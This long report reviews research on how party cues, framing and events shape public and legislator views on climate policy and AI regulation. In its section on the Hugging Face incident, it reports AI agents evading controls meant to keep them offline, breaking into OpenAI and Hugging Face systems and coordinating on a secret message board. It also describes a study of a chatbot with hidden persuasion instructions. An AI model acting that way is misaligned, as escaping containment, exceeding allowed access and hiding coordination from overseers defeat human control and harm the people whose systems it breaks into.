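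Even when the aim is a bargain, unwillingness to compromise can help or hurt. Suppose campaigners would accept a law requiring at least two months of government testing before a company releases an AI model, and companies would tolerate up to three, so the two sides could agree on anything from two to three months. If campaigners' supporters then become so committed that they insist on at least four, there is no deal and no testing. But if companies would actually have tolerated five, the same insistence leads to at least four months of testing, when campaigners might otherwise have settled for two.

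## What happens when a risk becomes a party issue?

When party leaders take opposite sides on a risk, many voters judge a policy partly by who proposed it. In American experiments on climate policy, changing only the party behind a proposal often changed support for it by about a tenth of the scale used to measure support. On AI, by contrast, Democrats and Republicans so far give similar answers about safety rules, though they disagree sharply about how President Trump has handled the technology.

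### How a party cue works

Suppose Congress is debating a cap-and-trade law, under which the government limits total carbon emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. A Republican voter who has never heard of the idea learns from the news that Democrats support it and Republicans oppose it. The voter sides with the Republicans, or against the Democrats, and only then looks for reasons, such as that the permits sound like a tax or that the government would have to run the scheme. A Democrat who hears the same news may remember that a similar scheme reduced acid rain. Both may believe that they judged the policy on its merits.

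*Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) describes a 2003 experiment by psychologist Geoffrey Cohen on how party endorsements affect support for a policy. Liberal and conservative students read about either a generous or a strict welfare policy. Cohen told them that 95% of one party's members in the House of Representatives supported it, but only 10% of the other party's did. Liberal students favoured whichever policy the Democrats supposedly backed, and conservative students favoured whichever the Republicans supposedly backed, even when its content suited the other side.

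Some scholars think relying on party cues is reasonable. Few people have time to study carbon pricing, and a party that shares their values will usually support policies they would have chosen themselves. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) objects that such cues are often unreliable and that voters may follow them mechanically. Most voters seem to share this concern. When Van Boven and colleagues asked people what a good citizen should do, 86% thought the content of a policy should influence them more than the parties' positions, and only 5% thought the opposite.

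If people use party cues mainly as a substitute for knowledge, the cues should matter most when people know least about a policy, and less when they hear good arguments. An experiment on climate policy contradicts the first prediction. The experiment on the nuclear ban treaty gives some support to the second, since official arguments changed more minds than group cues did.

### The same climate policy from either party

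In 2014 Van Boven and colleagues asked 1,056 Americans to read about a policy that members of Congress had supposedly proposed. Some read about cap-and-trade, which people associate with Democrats. Others read about a carbon tax with matching cuts to other taxes, which some prominent conservatives favour. The researchers also randomly varied whether House Democrats proposed the policy and House Republicans opposed it, or the reverse. Participants then rated their support from −3 to +3.

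In *What Shapes Public Support for Climate Change Mitigation Policies?*, Rinscheid, Pianta and Weber (2020) tested how endorsements affect support for climate policies, using an October 2018 survey of 1,520 Americans. Each person saw eight pairs of proposals for phasing out fossil-fuel cars in their state and eight pairs for expanding carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and usually buries it underground. The proposals varied at random in their endorser (the Democratic Party, the Republican Party, Greenpeace or an industry group) and in features such as cost and timing. Participants rated how likely they would be to vote for each proposal.

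The table shows average support in the two experiments. For the second, it includes only people who trusted one party and not the other (518 trusted the Democrats and 434 the Republicans).

| Experiment and policy | Participants | Support with Democratic backing | Support with Republican backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Boven and colleagues, both carbon policies (−3 to +3) | Democrats | 1.45 | 0.85 |
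| | Republicans | −0.07 | 0.67 |
| Rinscheid and colleagues, phasing out fossil-fuel cars | Trusted Democrats | 63.0% | 53.2% |
| | Trusted Republicans | 37.3% | 47.6% |
| Rinscheid and colleagues, carbon capture | Trusted Democrats | 52.6% | 49.2% |
| | Trusted Republicans | 25.6% | 29.7% |

A Republican sponsor had little effect on total support, because gains among Republicans roughly cancelled out losses among Democrats. But it greatly narrowed the gap between the two parties, from 1.52 points to 0.18 in the first experiment and from about 26 percentage points to 6 for the car phase-out. A bill that needs votes from both parties might therefore depend on a Republican sponsor.

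Neither experiment can show whether Republicans were following their own leaders or reacting against Democrats, because every proposal had an endorser. Research on trade suggests that people do react against the other side. In two experiments on a hypothetical free trade agreement, Ma and Miles (2025) found that support fell significantly among people who were told that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it.

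Rinscheid and colleagues had expected endorsements to matter more for carbon capture, since only 19% of participants were sure they had heard of it. But changing the endorsing party shifted support by only 3 or 4 points, compared with about 10 for the car phase-out. They suggest that people may need some basic knowledge of a subject before a party's endorsement can influence them much. Restrictions on cars may also have already reminded people of familiar arguments between the parties.

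Endorsements from Greenpeace and the industry groups generally had weaker effects than those from the parties. Information about other citizens also had little effect. Before rating the proposals, some participants read that people in their state were increasingly travelling in sustainable ways, and others read that few were. The encouraging text had no detectable effect, but the discouraging one lowered support for the car phase-out by about 3 points in the main analysis and by nearly 9 in a separate calculation by the researchers. Similar texts about public support for carbon capture had no significant effect. The texts may have had small effects that went undetected, because the sample was too small to reliably detect effects below about 4 points.

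### Mistaken beliefs about the other party

People also overestimate how partisan others are. Van Boven and colleagues asked participants to guess how the average Democrat and Republican would rate the same proposals. Participants guessed that Republicans would rate Democratic proposals at −0.82, but the actual average was close to zero. They expected Democrats to be roughly neutral about Republican proposals, but Democrats rated them at 0.85.

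Such mistakes could keep a division going. A Republican who privately likes a climate bill but thinks other Republicans hate it has a reason to keep quiet, and that silence makes the opposition look unanimous. Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina, told the researchers about a talk he gave to Republican legislators in Utah. Nobody asked a question afterwards, but some people told him privately that something had to be done.

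Participants who expected their party to be more opposed tended to be more opposed themselves. Van Boven and colleagues infer that telling people what their fellow partisans really think would reduce polarisation. But this part of their evidence is a correlation, which may arise because people assume that others in their party agree with them. The experiment did not test whether correcting people's mistaken beliefs about their party changes their own support.

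People were also more willing to email their representative in favour of a proposal from their own party. Among Democrats, 43% would do so for a Democratic proposal and 30% for a Republican one. Among Republicans, 30% would do so for a Republican proposal and 22% for a Democratic one. A Republican legislator deciding how to vote on a Democratic climate bill would therefore hear support mostly from Democrats.

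### What divided Americans over climate change?

Disbelief in climate change explains only part of Republican opposition to climate policy. In the 2016 survey by Van Boven and colleagues, 63% of Republicans believed in climate change, averaged across four statements, compared with 89% of Democrats. Many Republicans must therefore accept the problem and still reject the policies that Democrats propose.

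Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Democratic politicians unintentionally made Republicans more sceptical of climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism for each year from 1986 to 2014, and for each quarter from 2001. They used software to measure how often news coverage contained cues from party leaders, along with other possible causes of scepticism. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. They also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans to strengthen the case that the cues helped cause scepticism.

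On this account, a Republican who saw former Vice President Al Gore on the news warning about the climate learned mainly that climate change was a Democratic cause. Inglis has described his own early opposition this way, saying he had not looked into the science and knew only that "Al Gore was for it, and therefore I was against it".

Other explanations are possible for the historical part of this evidence. Democrats talk most about climate change when they are trying to pass a law, which is also when opponents of the law campaign hardest. In 2009, for example, the House voted on a cap-and-trade bill during a recession, so scepticism could have risen because of the bill's expected costs. An experiment avoids this problem, but reading one short text can't reproduce the effect of two decades of news.

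Many American conservatives reject the scientific consensus on both climate change and evolution, but perhaps for different reasons. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that how much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change but was unrelated to their views on evolution. This is what one would expect if doubts about climate change come largely from political leaders and doubts about evolution from another source, such as religion, rather than both from a general distrust of science. Tesler also found that climate opinion varied with leaders' rhetoric over time, between countries and in an experiment.

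The main rival explanation is that ideology and economic interest caused the split. Conservatives dislike taxes and regulation, and most climate policies involve one or the other. Fossil-fuel companies also had much to lose. Van Boven and colleagues cite research on ExxonMobil, which accepted climate science in internal documents while buying newspaper advertisements that cast doubt on it.

The carbon experiment tested one version of the ideological explanation. Conservatives designed the carbon tax to avoid enlarging the government, so if ideology drove opinion, Republicans should have preferred it to cap-and-trade, and more strongly than Democrats did. Participants rated the tax slightly higher (0.89 against 0.56), but the preference was no stronger among Republicans. This is good evidence that ordinary voters were not judging the two policies by conservative principles. It is weaker evidence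 against a general dislike of government action, which would lower support for both policies.

The results for carbon capture favour the rival view. Even with a Republican endorsement, people who trusted the Republican Party supported carbon capture about 20 points less than people who trusted the Democrats. Something other than the endorsement must explain this gap, though that could include years of earlier party cues as well as ideology.

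Merkley and Stecula also challenge the claim that industry misled the public, arguing in the Breakthrough Institute's *Who's to Blame for Climate Denialism?* that there is little evidence the misinformation campaign directly reached or influenced many people. But companies could have influenced voters indirectly. If they persuaded Republican politicians or paid for their campaigns, and Republican voters followed those politicians, then economic interest and party cues both contributed to the same result.

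Ideology and money may therefore explain why party leaders took sides, while cues explain how the disagreement spread to people without strong views. But leaders are not free to reverse it. After his family changed his mind about climate change, Inglis proposed a carbon tax with matching tax cuts. In 2010 he lost the Republican primary by a wide margin to a more conservative candidate.

### Do Democrats and Republicans disagree about AI rules?

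Early AI policy in the United States was not partisan. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support for regulation in both parties. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted took part, so respondents may have been unusually interested in AI, but the debates showed a similar pattern.

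Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new issue into a party fight: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who campaigns for it, and which existing policy area it falls under. A bill about AI in policing, for instance, becomes part of an old argument about crime and race, while one about AI in insurance pricing may not. Supporters of early AI laws often deliberately chose the less divisive area. The researchers think this has become harder since 2022, as lobbying has become better organised and legislators have moved on to stricter rules.

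Polls from 2026 show how much the party gap depends on the subject of the question. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* gives party figures for the AI Policy Institute's June question about reviewing advanced models. *Trump and AI* (2026) gives toplines from a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September.

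| What respondents supported or thought | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | Balara, May | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| A formal review of the most advanced models before release | Miami Herald, June | 76% | 64% | 12 |
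| Stricter regulation of AI | Reuters/Ipsos, October | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Coordinating with other countries on AI regulation | Balara, May | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 |
| Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September | 86% | 18% | 68 |

Two of these comparisons are especially useful because they come from the same respondents. In the Fox News poll, the parties were 6 points apart on protecting the public, which could be little more than chance, but about 20 points apart on international coordination. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about working with other governments long before AI became an issue, and Republicans are more likely to think it very important for America to lead in AI. Jacobson and colleagues describe this process, in which a new issue takes on the divisions of an older one.

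In the September survey, the parties were 7 points apart on safety and 68 points apart in their disapproval of Trump's record on AI. The president's name is a party cue, and many respondents were probably giving their opinion of Trump. But only 40% of Republicans approved of his AI policy and 42% were not sure, while 77% approved of his performance as president. Many Republicans had apparently not yet learned their party's position, or not yet adopted it.

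Other surveys also found little disagreement between the parties about regulation itself. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that majorities in both parties favoured five proposals then before Congress, although respondents also found merit in the argument that regulation could harm innovation. According to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, about two-thirds of the 1,330 adults in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey thought the government had done too little to control AI. Republicans were about as likely to think so as Democrats, even though their own party held the presidency.

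Politicians may be further apart on AI regulation than the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that Republican local officials were significantly less supportive than Democratic ones, both of AI regulation in general and of specific rules such as checking hiring software for bias. In Germany, a 2023 survey of 1,506 people also found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment, as well as on whether people thought existing rules were adequate (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, *Understanding support for AI regulation*, 2025).

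### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Voters can agree on a policy and still disagree about who should carry it out. Three polls in September 2026 produced different results on which party voters preferred on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. The gap was within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue on which Republicans led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters, of whom 64% thought the government needed to regulate AI. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%.

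Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between a 2-point Republican lead in one poll and a 13-point Democratic lead in the other. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on that 15-point difference would be about 8 points. The Democratic share was almost the same in both polls, at 40% and 42%, but in the Quinnipiac poll the Republican share was 13 points lower and the share choosing neither party was 11 points higher. The Republican lead in the first poll may therefore have depended on people with a weak preference, who would choose neither party if they felt free to do so.

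Two polls suggest that neither party has established a reputation on AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 13% volunteered that there was no difference between the parties on AI and 16% gave no opinion. Together, that is 29% who chose neither party, more than on any of the other six issues. On immigration, where both parties have well-known positions, only 9% chose neither. In the New York Times/Siena poll, Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30.

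None of these questions measured how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues. In the Fox News poll, 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but they did not have to weigh it against anything else, and few voters choose AI when asked for their top priorities. A Republican might want mandatory safety tests and trust Democrats more to introduce them, but still vote Republican because of immigration. Those answers would count as support for regulation and a Democratic advantage on AI, but neither would affect the election.

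Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, describes a Politico poll that asked people to imagine they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Of those polled, 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans said they would stop. Wilkins concludes that a candidate who opposed AI would easily beat one who supported it in a presidential election. But respondents were saying what they would do as developers, and voters choose a president for many other reasons.

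### What the parties propose

Republican leaders have mostly preferred light or voluntary rules. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes two failed attempts by the party's leaders to add a measure blocking state AI regulation to bills that Congress had to pass. Trump then ordered officials to draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The three polls on party trust do not show whether the accord changed the Republicans' reputation, because they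 were complete by the day of the signing.

Most of the main bills to regulate advanced AI come from the other side. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three less drastic proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

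- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would grant these powers without setting binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

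None of these had become law by early December.

Neither party fully fits the impression a voter might form, that Democrats want laws and Republicans want promises. Democrats disagree about whether to ban the most advanced AI or license it, and Rothschild notes that they lack a unified plan. Some Republicans have written AI legislation. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) describes a large proposal from Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The name is a party cue that might raise Republican support for the bill and lower Democratic support, whatever it contains.

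### Would a party label reduce support for an AI law?

Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment that attributes the same AI rule to different parties. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), in which participants read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. The researchers then asked whether the development and use of powerful AI should stop for now. In one group of 1,477 people who liked the Republican Party much more than the Democratic Party, about 41% said yes. This design can show how people react to a party's misuse of AI but not to its support for a law.

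Researchers could test the effect of party labels directly by describing the same licensing bill to everyone and randomly varying whether they attribute it to Democrats, Republicans, members of both parties or no named sponsor. Comparing the other versions with the one that names no sponsor would show whether a party label raises or lowers support, which the climate experiments could not show. The version with sponsors from both parties would be the most useful to campaigners, who could then judge how much support a single Republican backer would add.

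Until someone runs that test, the climate results allow only a rough guess. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a formal review without naming a party, 64% of Republicans supported it. For the car phase-out, changing the endorsement from Republican to Democratic lowered support by about 10 points among people who trusted the Republican Party. If presenting the review as a Democratic idea caused a similar drop, a small majority of Republicans would still favour it. But participants in the car phase-out study saw the endorsement only once, in a survey, whereas Americans have heard party leaders repeat opposing positions on climate change for decades.

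## Do framing effects survive counter-arguments, time and events?

Most framing experiments show people one side of an argument once and immediately ask for their opinions. Hoes and Gilardi's participants, for example, read five headlines about AI and then rated its risks. In a real debate, people also hear the other side, forget much of what they read, and learn about new events. Framing effects usually shrink then, though they don't always disappear. A real incident may make a warning about AI more believable than any expert could, but the evidence for this comes from a few focus groups.

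### When people hear both sides

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman did much of the early work on competing frames. In experiments published in 2007, they gave adults and students arguments about managing urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition between frames changed their effects but did not eliminate them. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it, so a campaign probably can't make up for a weak argument by repeating it.

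Experiments reported in a 2010 article varied the time between opposing messages. The messages tended to cancel out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Suppose an article about AI accidents raises support for a licensing law by 6 points, and an industry advertisement lowers it by 6. If people see both on the same day, support ends where it began. If they see the advertisement a month later, when half the article's effect has gone, support ends 3 points lower than it started.

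Chong and Druckman, in *Counter-Framing Effects*, found that when and how often a campaign should reply to its opponents depends on the audience. People who were motivated to form a strong opinion from the first frame tended to defend it against later frames. Many Americans have strong opinions about climate change, but probably far fewer have them about licences for AI companies, so the last argument before a vote could matter more for AI than for climate change.

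### Four arguments for climate action and one against

*Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (McCright, Charters and colleagues, 2016) tested whether favourable frames can withstand climate change denial. In early 2014, 1,591 Americans from Mechanical Turk each read one of ten invented news articles. All ten mentioned a report by the UN's panel of climate scientists and calls to cut emissions. Eight added about 300 words presenting the cuts as good for the economy, national security or public health, or as stewardship of God's creation. Half of the ten ended with 142 words of common arguments that human-caused climate change is not real.

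The economic and security frames each made people more optimistic about the benefit they described. On a seven-point scale, readers of the economic frame rated the effect of emissions policies on the economy 1.16 points higher than the control group did. With the denial text added, the gain was 0.83, although the drop could have been due to chance (p = .06). The gain from the security frame fell from 1.00 to 0.66, so both frames kept about 70% of their effect.

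The health frame had a smaller effect (0.36), which was no longer statistically significant when readers also saw the denial text. The Christian frame had no significant effect alone. It seemed to work alongside the denial text, but only among non-religious readers, and McCright and colleagues suspect this was a quirk of their sample.

But people can believe that a policy would help the economy without wanting the policy. The researchers also measured belief in climate change, acceptance of climate science, awareness of the consequences, and support for cutting emissions. The economic frame raised support for cutting emissions, but this was the only significantly favourable effect among the 16 tested (four frames on four outcomes), and one such result in 16 could easily be due to chance.

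The denial text lowered all four outcomes. For policy support, its estimated effect on a given reader is −0.76 + 0.12 × ideology, where ideology runs from 1 (extremely conservative) to 7 (extremely liberal). The average loss is therefore smaller than the published coefficient of −0.76 suggests. The table applies this formula and the matching one for belief in climate change.

| Reader's ideology | Effect on support for cutting emissions | Effect on belief in climate change |
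|---|---|---|
| Extremely conservative (1) | −0.64 | −0.58 |
| Moderate (4) | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Average participant (4.68) | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| Extremely liberal (7) | +0.08 | +0.02 |

The average loss was about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, mostly among conservatives. It would probably be somewhat larger nationally, because the sample was more liberal than the public.

This result resembles that of the nuclear ban treaty experiment, in which official criticism was effective. However, the design gave the denial text some advantages. Every article already urged action on emissions, so the favourable frames could only strengthen an argument that the control group had also read, while the denial text introduced a new one. The denial text also came last, and about 800 people read it, compared with about 320 for each favourable frame, which made a small effect easier to detect.

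McCright and colleagues suggest that the denial message affected all four outcomes because Americans knew its claims so well. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of saturation, which predicts that a familiar message should have little effect. Perhaps the text reminded conservatives of doubts they already had, as criticism of a treaty may revive suspicions of cheating.

In surveys by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation and the AI Policy Institute, most respondents still supported AI rules after seeing brief arguments against them. But neither survey compared people who saw the objections with people who didn't, so the results can't show how much the objections reduced support.

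Opponents of regulation can also choose poor arguments. Engagious tested a "techno-optimistic" script in its focus groups in summer 2026, and participants did not believe many of its claims about health, food production and the economy. They also rejected the idea of AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children. A campaign that talked about China or incompetent regulators would probably do better, because many conservatives in the same groups already had those worries.

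### How quickly do effects fade?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, provide a benchmark for repeated persuasion, although they did not study a dangerous technology. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After the voters had used it as they normally would for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups.

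For the next eight weeks, one group used a version of the chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

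The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 point on the same proposal, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

In an eight-week study of hidden persuasion by a chatbot, basic income came up surprisingly rarely. Participants averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it if the chatbot argued for it and 1.8 if the chatbot argued against it, and 40% had none, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings.

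Low exposure explains only part of the difference. If the whole effect came from the 60% who had at least one such conversation, it would be about 0.057 standard deviations among them, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a conversation about the subject.

Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point shift immediately after the conversation, when it was probably largest. An earlier test on the same platform gives some idea of how such effects fade. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60% of that effect (0.101) remained three weeks later.

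If the effect kept fading at that rate, it would halve about every four weeks and fall to about 0.02 after twelve weeks. Both estimates are imprecise, so the true rate could be much slower or faster. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded equally fast, it would be about 0.22 after three weeks, still six times that of the hidden arguments.

Most people encounter arguments about AI risk in passing, as a headline or a remark in an interview, whereas participants in survey experiments are paid to read a whole text. These experiments therefore tend to show how a message affects people who give it their full attention, which a campaign still has to win.

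### The Hugging Face incident in focus groups

A dramatic event can attract attention and serve as evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, the company's AI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the AI agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

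Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI risk at the time. It held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and again on 13 and 20 August. In these "dial tests", participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

The first-round script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Second-round participants found catastrophic risks plausible, whereas first-round participants had treated them as conjecture. Most in the second round had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

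A conservative might suspect the motives of an executive who warns about a product while selling it. The incident, by contrast, gave participants something that had already happened. This fits the finding by Ward and colleagues that vivid stories raise concern about AI, although the most compelling story in their study was invented.

But the second script differed in other ways. Engagious dropped the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which had not been particularly compelling, and used the claim that AI is "dehumanizing", which scored much better. The new script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Either change could have made people more receptive, and so could removing the executives, even if nothing had replaced them. Engagious had no control group and published neither the size of its groups nor their dial scores, so the result is only a promising idea for an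 experiment.

The incident also seems to have changed beliefs about the danger more than opinions on policy. In the first round, participants already supported six specific policies, including safety testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In the second round, conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and still preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

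### Competing accounts of the same incident

Engagious's focus groups compared a warning from executives with a story about a real incident. Engagious chose the wording of both, so the groups did not really compare the effect of words with that of an event. OpenAI had admitted its role in the incident on 21 July, a week before the first round, yet most participants in the second round learned about the incident from the script.

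New details also became public between the rounds. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first disclosed the agents' secret message board in a talk on 5 August, so even people who followed the news closely in July could not have known about it.

People who did follow the story saw several versions of it. The Associated Press described AI systems breaking out of a testing environment, and one local version of its story ran under the headline *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-school and stoppable. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the independent investigators and published by Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last.

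In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead argued that no single company working in secret could solve AI safety, and called for broad access to AI for everyone defending computer systems. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) describes how the Republican senator Josh Hawley, by contrast, used warnings about existential risk to support an inquiry into OpenAI's "reckless" leadership.

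These accounts are compatible on the basic facts but suggest different remedies. If the incident was an early sign that people are losing control of AI, it supports limits on building more powerful systems, but if it was a stoppable attack, better ordinary security might be enough. Delangue's version could even count against rules that restrict access to powerful models.

### How to separate an event from its framing

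Polls taken after the incident can't show whether it changed public opinion. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), 59% of Americans in August 2026 wanted strict regulation of AI because of its risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, but many other events happened in that time.

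A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) is a better baseline. It ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's admission, and repeated some questions from February and March. Asking those questions again soon after the incident would have shown whether opinion began to change faster than before.

A real effect could be too small for even this comparison to detect. If a quarter of Americans heard about the incident and support for regulation rose by 8 points among them, national support would rise by only 2 points, which is less than the margin of error of nearly 4 points for a change between two separate surveys of this size. Comparing people who had heard of the incident with those who had not wouldn't solve the problem, because people who follow technology news differ in other ways. Researchers who studied *The Day After* faced a similar difficulty, because publicity had reached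 even those who did not watch it.

An experiment could separate the ingredients. Researchers would recruit people who had not heard of the incident, randomly assign them texts of the same length, and ask everyone about the same law. Three comparisons would be especially useful:

| Texts to compare | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| The incident as a fact, or the same incident as something experts think could happen | Whether it matters that the event really happened |
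| The incident as a sign of losing control, or as an ordinary security failure | How much the framing of a real event matters |
| The incident, or a warning from AI company leaders | Whether the Engagious result holds when the rest of the script stays the same |

Some participants in each group should also read a reply from opponents of regulation, and the researchers should question everyone again a month later. If about 65% of people support the law, each text would need about 2,200 readers for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference. To learn about conservatives, researchers would need that many conservatives per text. After the study, they would have to tell the people who read the hypothetical version that the incident was real.

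Such an experiment would still leave out the effects an event has through officials' responses. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident. Most participants in the focus groups later that month had still not heard of the incident.

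## Do legislators and officials respond to framing as the public does?

Legislators would have to pass any law licensing AI companies, and officials would have to enforce it, but researchers have run far fewer framing experiments on these groups than on the public. In the largest one about AI, American state legislators showed as much interest in emails about ethics as in emails about technological competition, but the researchers did not ask whether the legislators supported a law. There is better evidence that officials take public opinion into account, at least when someone tells them what it is.

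### Emails to 7,300 legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested whether stories or facts did more to interest legislators in AI policy. In late 2021, they worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to a webinar. Each legislator received one of six emails at random, each pairing one of three kinds of content with one of two frames.

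The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, only background about the think tank. The frame was either technological competition or ethics. For example, one story described the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another described the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software.

Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The two frames did equally well. This was true regardless of party, according to *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024).

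These percentages are relative to the control group's engagement rate. If that rate were 10%, the rates would be 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for stories. With about 2,400 legislators receiving each kind of content, the 0.6-point difference would have a margin of error of about 2 points, so the experiment doesn't show that stories work better than expert information. It also can't show whether either frame increased interest, because every email used one or the other.

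Clicks are weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. A legislator who opposes AI rules might read a fact sheet to prepare an argument against them, and in some offices an assistant probably did the clicking. Stories can also attract attention while reducing support. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) reports that narrative messages could make state legislators less supportive of childcare policies.

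Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring support in an experiment he described to the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. He met with about 75 legislators in a Southern state to brief them on real bills, randomly varying the information they received. The briefings produced about one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed. Cosponsoring is a public commitment, so it is much stronger evidence of persuasion than a click. But Zelizer tested the effect of information, not of different frames.

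In the email experiment, legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to engage, as were those in legislatures with more resources. The first result may matter less now, because AI has become much more familiar. State legislators introduced 191 bills about it in 2023.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys of elected county, city and township officials in 2022 (524 people) and 2023 (504 people), before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

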